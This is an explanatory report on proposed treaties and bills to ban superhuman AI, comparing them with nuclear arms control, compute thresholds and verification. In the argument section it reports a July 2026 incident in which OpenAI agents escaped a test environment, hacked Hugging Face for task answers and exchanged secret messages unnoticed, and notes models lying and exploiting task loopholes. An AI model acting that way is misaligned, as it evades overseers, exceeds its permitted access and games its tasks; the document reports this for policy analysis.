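# Banning human-level and superhuman AI by treaty, and why nuclear arms control is hard to copy

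## What would be banned, and how nuclear weapons are controlled

A ban on human-level or superhuman artificial intelligence would be an agreement among governments not to build such systems or let anyone on their territory build them. No such agreement exists. Scientists, campaigners and some legislators want one, mostly because they fear that people could not keep control of machines more capable than themselves, and most of them cite nuclear treaties as the model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and patterned its preamble on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would lead to human extinction.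 Whether the nuclear model fits depends on what a ban would forbid and what the nuclear treaties do.

### Human level and beyond

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks, including reading, reasoning, remembering, planning and learning. Superintelligence is AI that is substantially better than humans at all or nearly all of those tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

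These definitions are hard to apply. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to make the human level measurable by setting the bar at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and borrowing the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Machines score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, points out that a machine must therefore reach parity in every domain. The systems of 2025 did not pass because they were strong on knowledge but weak on storing long-term memories. They might have passed under a definition that looked only at average performance. The comparison also notes that the 2025 definition leaves open whether a machine qualifies if it can do everything when asked but undertakes nothing by itself. Models have improved a great deal since those tests, which makes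 the choice of definition more pressing, because a government accused of building AGI could dispute whether a machine must reach parity in every domain or whether it must act without being asked.

Definitions of superintelligence vary too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched a public call for a prohibition in October 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Scher and colleagues refer to all cognitive tasks in their introduction, but their treaty text defines superintelligence as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could test for that, the draft presumes that anyone who trains an AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying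 to build superintelligence. Its drafters would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit the amount of computing, which an inspector can in principle measure.

"Human-like", a common phrase in public debate, is also ambiguous. It may mean that a machine can do what people do, or that it is conscious and has feelings of its own. A ban based on ability would aim to prevent dangerously powerful machines, whether or not they feel anything. A ban based on consciousness might aim to avoid creating beings that can suffer, and it would need a test for machine consciousness, which scientists do not have. It would also permit a superintelligence that felt nothing while forbidding a weak machine that felt pain. The treaty proposals of recent years concern ability.

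### How developers make a model

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying numerical strength, called weights. Developers feed a model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so nobody writes the model's abilities line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main stages of training. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller sets of examples and with rewards for good answers.

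This work runs on AI chips, which specialise in performing huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The common yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which can carry out about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision treaty drafters use for counting, and which cost roughly $30,000 in 2025. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. A single H100 at full speed would take about 128 years to perform that many operations, and ten thousand would take less than five days, though chips in practice run well below full speed. Large training runs therefore need large, expensive collections of hardware, which is the main reason a ban might be enforceable. It is also why many proposals contain a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which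 a rule applies. The draft treaty's outright prohibition starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the figure for R1.

However, a fixed threshold allows more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that this algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take about 10²² in four years. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements were also coming increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use, neither of which is included in a count of pre-training operations.

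Training an AI system produces a file of hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the file costs next to nothing. Some developers publish their models as open weights, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall. Even someone without the file can get part of its value through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

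*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that designing and assembling a nuclear bomb is relatively simple, and that the hardest step is getting the uranium or plutonium. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to get that material, while someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

### Three kinds of nuclear agreement

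States began looking for ways to control atomic energy in 1945. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control, failed in 1946. Serious negotiation followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Baker sorts the resulting treaties into three groups: agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits agreed between the two superpowers, and bans on testing.

Non-proliferation agreements keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The main one is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). All other parties agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the five to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),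 founded in 1957, checks that these states comply through a system called safeguards. Each non-nuclear state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and IAEA inspectors measure the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. Baker considers the treaty's coverage nearly universal, with a few important gaps: India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons.

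Arms limitation treaties cap the weapons that rivals already have. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969 and reached two agreements by May 1972. One restricted each side's missile defences, and the other stopped both from starting to build new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Each side monitored the other with satellites and other intelligence tools, known as national technical means, without any outside agency. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, trace how the two governments later came to accept much closer scrutiny. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave inspectors access to missile bases and to the sites where the weapons were destroyed. START I, from 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, and its inspection protocol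 ran to 74 pages. The last of these treaties, New START, was signed by Presidents Obama and Medvedev in 2010 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range weapons (Drozdenko, 2026, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*).

Test bans forbid an activity that states rely on to develop new weapons, but leave existing arsenals in place. Washington and Moscow first discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. So their 1963 treaty covered only the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where each side could look for violations with its own sensors, and the nuclear powers kept testing underground. A 1974 treaty limited the two superpowers' underground tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite that limit as a precedent for a numerical limit on AI training, because it too was meant to hold back the largest and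 most dangerous designs.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, and a network of about 300 stations monitors for shock waves and airborne particles. The treaty has never entered into force because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The United States, Russia and China are among those that refuse, according to Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The ban has still had considerable effect. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a physicians' movement for abolishing nuclear weapons, describes all the signatories as compliant, but President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny.

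Baker judges the record of inspections favourably. In each of the three groups, the strongest inspection system that states widely adopted has had no known major failure, and it detected the few serious attempts at cheating. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite IAEA inspections, which focused on the sites a government had declared. Governments then strengthened the inspections, and Baker finds this encouraging because every strong system grew out of a weaker one.

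Even when inspectors do their job of detecting violations, a treaty can still collapse. The 1987 missile treaty ended in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and their joint commission failed to settle the matter. This is a serious problem for an AI ban, because governments that learned of a violation through good monitoring of data centres would still have to agree on what to do.

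### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Nuclear arms control, which advocates of an AI ban hold up as a model, is in poor condition. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, leaving the United States and Russia without legally binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons. Russia had offered to observe the central limits for another year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* records that the offer came without verification, and that Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the American government never formally replied. It wanted a broader treaty covering Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador declined to negotiate "at this stage" and repeated China's old position that the two largest nuclear powers should cut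 first. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did.

The conference at which the NPT's 191 parties review the treaty every five years closed on 22 May 2026 without consensus on a final document, the third such failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that a sentence about Iran was a main obstacle. The American delegation insisted on wording that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The treaty's obligations still stand, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out in *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026). She also warned the treaty's five nuclear powers not to assume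 that other states will keep their side of the bargain if the five neglect disarmament.

When Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no negotiations on limits are under way. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the dialogue useful but "woefully insufficient", because the five recognised nuclear powers have held a similar one since 2010 with no tangible result on disarmament.

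The nuclear analogy is weak for the two countries on which an AI ban would most depend, the United States and China, which would be the founding members of the council governing the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They have never had a nuclear arms limitation treaty with each other, and the series of American-Russian treaties that might have served as a model has ended. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear "peers", but its researchers think that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements. History also gives some reason for hope, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits while they were still adversaries and had only satellites and spies to check compliance.

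### What a ban has to settle

Anyone drafting a treaty against AGI or superintelligence has to decide first which systems or activities to ban, and whether to ban them permanently or until some condition is met. The drafters then have to decide whether to deny the technology to everyone, leave it with a few states as the NPT does with nuclear weapons, or entrust it to a joint body. Neither decision will last if companies and governments keep building what they say they fear, so the drafters need to understand why they do. The treaty also needs something inspectors can count, as the IAEA's inspectors count uranium and plutonium. AI chips are the obvious candidate, but inspectors would have to examine how owners use them without learning commercial and military secrets. Better methods can make up for a shortage of chips, so the drafters also have to decide how far to restrict research and knowledge.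 Someone then has to stop violators before the forbidden system exists. If governments won't accept all of this, the remaining question is which smaller agreements they have been willing to accept.

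## The calls for a ban and what each would forbid

In April 2000, long before any machine could hold a conversation, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and because small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, whereas a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large programme. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. The American decision to abandon biological weapons encouraged him, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct modelled on the Hippocratic oath. But he did not specify which experiments had to stop, so governments could not have enforced his proposal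 as written.

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a more definite proposal for a different reason, his worry that machines might suffer. He asked for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. Engineers who do not understand consciousness might create it by accident, and because software is easy to copy, one mistake could lead to suffering on an enormous scale. His proposal is a moratorium, which lasts for a fixed time or until some condition is met, rather than a prohibition, which has no fixed end.

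The first call to reach a wide public came in March 2023, less than four months after the release of ChatGPT. More than 1,000 scientists and industry figures, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute. The letter asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" (quoted in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused. The limit would have been hard to enforce, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing GPT-4 took and nobody can measure how powerful a model is before it exists.

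### Bans that end when developers can show control

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Because the ban would end if both conditions were met, it is strictly a moratorium, though possibly a very long one. Tens of thousands of people signed. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

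The Statement is short and therefore easy to sign, which probably helps explain why Hinton and Bannon both signed it. A government putting it into practice would have to work out almost all the details. The Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or whether public support would mean a favourable opinion poll, a vote in parliament or a referendum. Companies could claim a consensus early by counting their own researchers, or a small group of sceptics could deny one for decades.

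Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, had published a fuller plan earlier in 2025 in an essay, *Keep the Future Human*. He sees the danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but has little autonomy. Aguirre would keep developers away from systems that are strong in all three respects through hard limits on the computing used to train and run a model, and heavier legal liability for developers whose systems come close.

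He has since described how such a ban might be lifted. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, quotes the wording with approval. Developers could keep building narrow tools, as well as systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could build anything stronger only after showing "with high assurance" that they can align and control it, and an independent authority would judge the proof. Medicines reach the market in roughly the same way, with the burden of proof on the company. The proposal also specifies who decides, which the Statement leaves open. However, the authority would need a way to recognise adequate proof, and researchers do not have one for superintelligence.

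### ControlAI and the British bill

ControlAI, a London non-profit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, has taken the idea to legislators. More than 100 British parliamentarians have backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated a question from Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). By July, Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the campaign, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari had endorsed it, according to Fortune (2026).

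ControlAI then drafted a bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. According to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the text would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict its precursors, and commit the country to opening negotiations on a treaty. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that the bill covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they are able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Offenders could face large fines or prison. The firm also points out that bills from individual members very rarely become law. The government told reporters asking about the campaign that existing rules already regulate AI.

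Even if it passed, the British law would directly restrain few of the leading developers. Berger herself describes the country as completely reliant on American and Chinese models. The law would be useful to ControlAI diplomatically, because other parliaments could copy its text.

ControlAI argues in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that any country gains by banning superintelligence, even if no other country does, because an uncontrollable system threatens its host country first. But the group says that the precursors, including the equipment and techniques needed to build superintelligence, often have other uses, and that a country that gave them up alone would be disarming itself. This puts ControlAI at odds with some of its allies. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, a U.S. Senate bill that would stop all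 such construction until Congress passes AI safety legislation. ControlAI calls a domestic ban on data centres "unilateral disarmament". The criticism is fair with regard to superintelligence, since developers could rent or build the same computing abroad.

### A treaty that limits training

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits how much computing goes into making an AI, rather than what the AI can do. The United States and China would lead a coalition that every other country could join. Members would count and monitor AI chips, restrict some research, and put pressure on countries that stayed outside. The halt would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which the drafters think may take decades. They want it to begin before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research, because such a system could produce superintelligence faster than governments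 could react.

Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and would be monitored. Training below 10²² would be unrestricted.

The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1 is above it, and so is gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released with open weights in 2025, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Neither was the strongest model of its year. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and because setting the limit too high could be fatal, which is far worse than the money and convenience lost by setting it too low. The treaty would forbid only new training above the limit, so people could keep using existing models, and the technology would stay near its level on the day of signing.

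An obvious way round this is to keep improving an existing model. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a version of the same proposal that addresses this by counting any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and forbidding post-training runs above 10²³ operations. To seek approval for training, a government would send a new international agency all the training code and an estimate of the computing involved, and would give inspectors supervised access to the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, although the agency could extend the deadline. Its staff could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if they saw worrying abilities. The agency's council could, by a two-thirds vote, make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles,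 medical technology and similar uses, even above 10²⁴ operations.

The drafters call their thresholds guesses, and the agency's director could change them immediately in an emergency. After thirty days, the change would need the council's agreement. This power is essential because better methods keep raising what a given amount of computing can produce. To hold AI at a constant level of ability, the agency would have to cut the computing limit repeatedly, and work that now needs only approval would eventually become illegal. The other way to keep the limit meaningful is to slow the improvement in methods, so the treaty restricts research as well as chips.

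### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

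The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, defined it as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. That wording would also have banned human-level AI, or AGI. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI. Under the first definition, a prosecutor could have cited his statement as evidence. The bill as introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment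 of humanity.

A second ban in the bill may matter more, because it could apply immediately. It would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) counts six listed traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

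The bill would also pause all work on systems that take 10²⁵ operations or more to train. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would also have to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide.

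Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Trump told the United Nations that same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones in turn. He hopes some Republicans will vote for it.

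Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, opposes Sanders's proposal because he thinks a permanent ban by one country would guarantee that the United States falls behind. He can see a case for a pause of several years, and in 2023 he urged the Senate to create an AI agency. He prefers Aguirre's conditional wording because it gives companies a reason to do the safety research. A permanent ban could end only through another act of Congress, however good the research became.

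Sobel answered the fear of falling behind by arguing in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon a country could wield. If he is right, a country that renounces it unilaterally gives up nothing worth having. But his argument covers only a system that can't be controlled. The models just short of it have commercial and military value that their owners can use, and the American bill would pause or forbid those as well. ControlAI's own reasoning about precursors therefore counts against this part of the bill until other countries agree to the same limits.

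### Testing the definitions

Nuclear negotiators had less trouble with definitions. The NPT does not define a nuclear weapon. It defines only a nuclear-weapon state, as one that had built and exploded a device before 1 January 1967. Diplomats could leave the weapon undefined because everyone knew what a bomb was and because inspectors check quantities of nuclear material. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so every proposal needs a way to recognise one or a precursor to one.

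| Proposal | What marks the forbidden system | Rule for weaker systems |
|---|---|---|
| Metzinger | A risk of consciousness | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Ability well beyond all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| Aguirre | Intelligence, generality and autonomy together, with limits on computing | Narrow tools and systems well below the frontier may continue |
| ControlAI's British bill | Ability to defeat human authorities | Monitoring and restriction of precursors |
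| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations | Approval above 10²², freedom below |
| Sanders and Casar | Ability beyond humans in most domains, or to disempower humanity | Ban on any precursor trait, pause at 10²⁵ operations |

A limit based on human ability is the easiest to explain but one of the hardest to enforce, because examiners can only test a finished model, and by then the forbidden system exists, perhaps on thousands of chips. Examiners would also have to agree on which domains to test and which humans to compare the model with. Depending on those choices, the ban may cover a harmless system that excels at many office tasks and allow a dangerous one. A model that surpassed every human at hacking, persuasion and AI research but was mediocre at most other things would not beat people in most domains, yet people might still lose control of it.

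Definitions based on the power to defeat humanity or its governments describe the danger directly, so they would cover a specialist of that kind, but there is no safe way to test for that power. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A court could apply that definition after a disaster, but it would give very little guidance to a company deciding whether to begin a training run next month. The wording of Sobel's bill may also be too broad, since a good enough hacking program can already circumvent the authorities and seriously damage national security.

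Banning precursor traits lets regulators act earlier, because evaluators can test whether a model helps with weapons design or breaks into computers years before anyone builds a superintelligence. But the American list sets no thresholds for these traits, so it could cover models that already exist. Scher and colleagues report that current models lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts, so they can already deceive humans. Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release in September described existing models as able to automate research to build smarter AI and to get round restrictions to hack into computers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts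 as "greatly" accelerating research, but it would be hard to dispute that such models automate some of it.

Read literally, the bill would make today's leading models illegal to possess. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, so a developer who suspected that a model might show one of the traits would take a serious risk by training it. Some supporters would welcome this, but Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and has praised medical breakthroughs. A version that set a threshold for each trait, such as the share of research work a model can do unaided, would give developers fair warning and keep the advantage of early testing.

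Consciousness is an unworkable threshold for a ban because scientists have no test for it and disagree about what produces it. Metzinger's ban might cover many ordinary designs if a regulator followed a theory that ties consciousness to how a system shares information internally, but it would cover almost none under a theory that requires living tissue.

A limit on computing is the only one of these lines that an inspector can check in advance, because the number of chips a developer plans to use and the number of days they will run roughly determine the number of operations. But the amount of computing is only loosely related to danger. A large weather-forecasting model might exceed the limit and threaten nobody, which is why the treaty needs exceptions, while a new method could make a small training run dangerous.

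Training R1 or gpt-oss-120B took more than the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations but less than the American pause's limit of 10²⁵, so developers could train new models of that size under the pause but not under the treaty. As methods improve, though, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would eventually take fewer than 10²⁴ and fall below the treaty's limit too, unless somebody lowered it.

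The most workable design uses a compute threshold to select projects for inspection, and tests for precursor abilities, with stated levels, to determine what happens to those projects. The treaty website's version comes close to this between 10²² and 10²⁴, where inspectors can stop a run because of the abilities the model shows. Above 10²⁴, it considers only the amount of compute.

### The argument for a ban

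Scher and colleagues argue for a halt much as most other supporters do. Several companies openly intend to build machines that surpass people at every cognitive task. They may succeed soon, particularly once AI systems can do AI research and so help build their successors. Some of the experts cited in the draft expect AI to reach that point between 2028 and 2033, and substantially superhuman systems to follow within months or a few years.

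Developers do not know how to give such a machine safe goals. Training sets the weights automatically, so engineers cannot write in a preference by hand. If developers cannot stop today's models from lying or exploiting loopholes in their tasks, they have little reason to expect much stronger ones to obey. The sponsors of the American bill make the same argument, citing a July 2026 safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face to look for answers to their assignment. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders adds in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

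A superintelligence with the wrong goals could then permanently remove people from power. It might do so to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Engineers learn from accidents with most technologies, but the first serious accident with a superintelligence might leave nobody in a position to learn from it.

The final step is to judge whether the risk is acceptable. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Governments require strict precautions at nuclear plants against dangers hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Scher and colleagues conclude that a 10% risk is intolerable, and that licensing would not reduce it enough because regulators know no more than companies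 about how to make such a system safe. They also think a halt by one country would not be enough, since they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began.

Of these steps, the claim that developers lack reliable control has good evidence, which the July incident strengthened. The evidence that a stronger system would seize power and keep it is much weaker. The escaped agents were still trying to finish their assignment, and OpenAI eventually found them. The survey measures opinion about a kind of machine that no respondent had studied, and most respondents gave a figure below 10%. Even so, the argument does not depend on certainty, or even on a majority of experts. A reader who thinks the chance of extinction is one in fifty can accept every step. The argument does depend on a halt making the eventual outcome safer, which its supporters discuss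 less. For that to happen, researchers would have to use the time well, and no one could be allowed to finish the work in secret.

### Objections

A ban would deprive people of the benefits of better AI, including new medicines. Supporters reply that it would leave most useful AI alone. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, told California Insider that governments can restrict superintelligence and its precursors "while leaving untouched many benign specialised AI applications", and the draft treaty allows exceptions for medical technology. This reply is only partly convincing, because much of the recent progress has come from large general models, which the treaty would freeze. The treaty's drafters admit that it means giving up beneficial capabilities.

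About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. Each year of delay would then mean the deaths of 0.75% of the people now living. If the delay lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, it would save 10% of them on average, which would justify waiting about 13 years. A one-point reduction would justify about 16 months. Anyone who also counts future generations, or who expects superintelligence to prevent fewer deaths, should accept a much longer wait. On these rough figures, a pause of some years is easy to defend, but a halt of several decades is defensible only for someone who believes that it removes a great deal of risk or who gives weight to people not yet born.

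Critics also fear that governments would misuse the powers a ban requires. Marcus warns that the American bill would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". Under the treaty, officials would inspect large collections of chips, read the code for medium-sized training projects and supervise some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues concede that this creates openings for authoritarian abuse, but they consider the danger smaller than on the present course, where whoever controls the strongest AI could use it for mass surveillance, propaganda and policing.

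The comparison favours them on hardware. The treaty would leave alone any cluster of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would visit data centres and have no reason to enter homes. Controls on research are more intrusive because they limit what people may study and publish. Vague definitions are also a danger. The first summary of the American bill counted "undermining the U.S. government" as a way of disempowering humanity, and an administration sensitive to criticism could stretch that phrase to cover a system that helps its critics. A law that relied on numbers and named abilities would give officials less room for interpretation.

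Other opponents doubt that the risk is real enough to legislate against. Marcus thinks the bill neglects the harm AI does now in favour of hypothetical machines that plot against humanity, and Reason complains that it would ban systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done. Axios notes that some people regard talk of an AI apocalypse as advertising for the companies. Supporters answer that a law that applies only after irreversible harm is useless, and that governments forbid private citizens to own nuclear bombs without waiting for one of them to set one off.

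But every government that negotiated over nuclear weapons knew about Hiroshima, whereas an AI ban has to rest on forecasts and on failures in weaker systems. Precaution is reasonable under such uncertainty, but it is a poor basis for a rule that no later evidence can change. The conditional bans in the Statement and in Aguirre's proposal are therefore better than the American bill's permanent prohibition, because they let developers proceed if they can show that the fears were exaggerated.

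Some critics would develop defences instead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 for speeding up technologies that protect people, such as secure software and better defences against pandemics, and for spreading them widely so that no single group dominates. This requires no global agreement, and much of it is worth doing even if superintelligence never arrives. Scher and colleagues consider this and other alternatives inadequate because nobody knows how to align an advanced AI, whoever owns it.

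Their answer is strongest against the idea that defenders could rely on their own superintelligence, since it would pose the same control problem. It is weaker for AI systems that precede superintelligence, because secure software would make it harder for misbehaving agents to break out of a test, and vaccines would lessen the harm from a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help. Defence can therefore reduce the harm from AI up to roughly human level and give governments more time. It may be enough if abilities rise slowly and many developers have similarly capable systems, but it cannot replace a ban if a single system may become far more capable than everything guarding against it.

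## Who may hold the technology

Governments that agreed superintelligence was too dangerous for open competition could still disagree about who may have it. They could forbid it to everyone, allow it only to a few recognised states, let one leading state or alliance build it first, or place it under a jointly owned international body. Diplomats faced the same choices with nuclear weapons. They tried and failed to agree on joint ownership in 1946, and two decades later settled for recognising the states that already had the bomb.

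### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the American government asked a committee and a panel of advisers how the world might control atomic energy. Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, led the committee, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the panel. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied much of the reasoning. The advisers rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors because plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and inspectors would have had to guess how each government meant to use its plants.

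The advisers proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Countries could run only safer facilities, such as small research reactors. A government that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. Scher and colleagues similarly presume that anyone who trains an AI above their limit without permission is seeking superintelligence.

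When Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, he added swift penalties for any country that broke the agreement. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the roughly nine it had, but only once the whole control system was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the steps in the opposite order. Governments would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Arrangements for control would follow, and the veto would stay.

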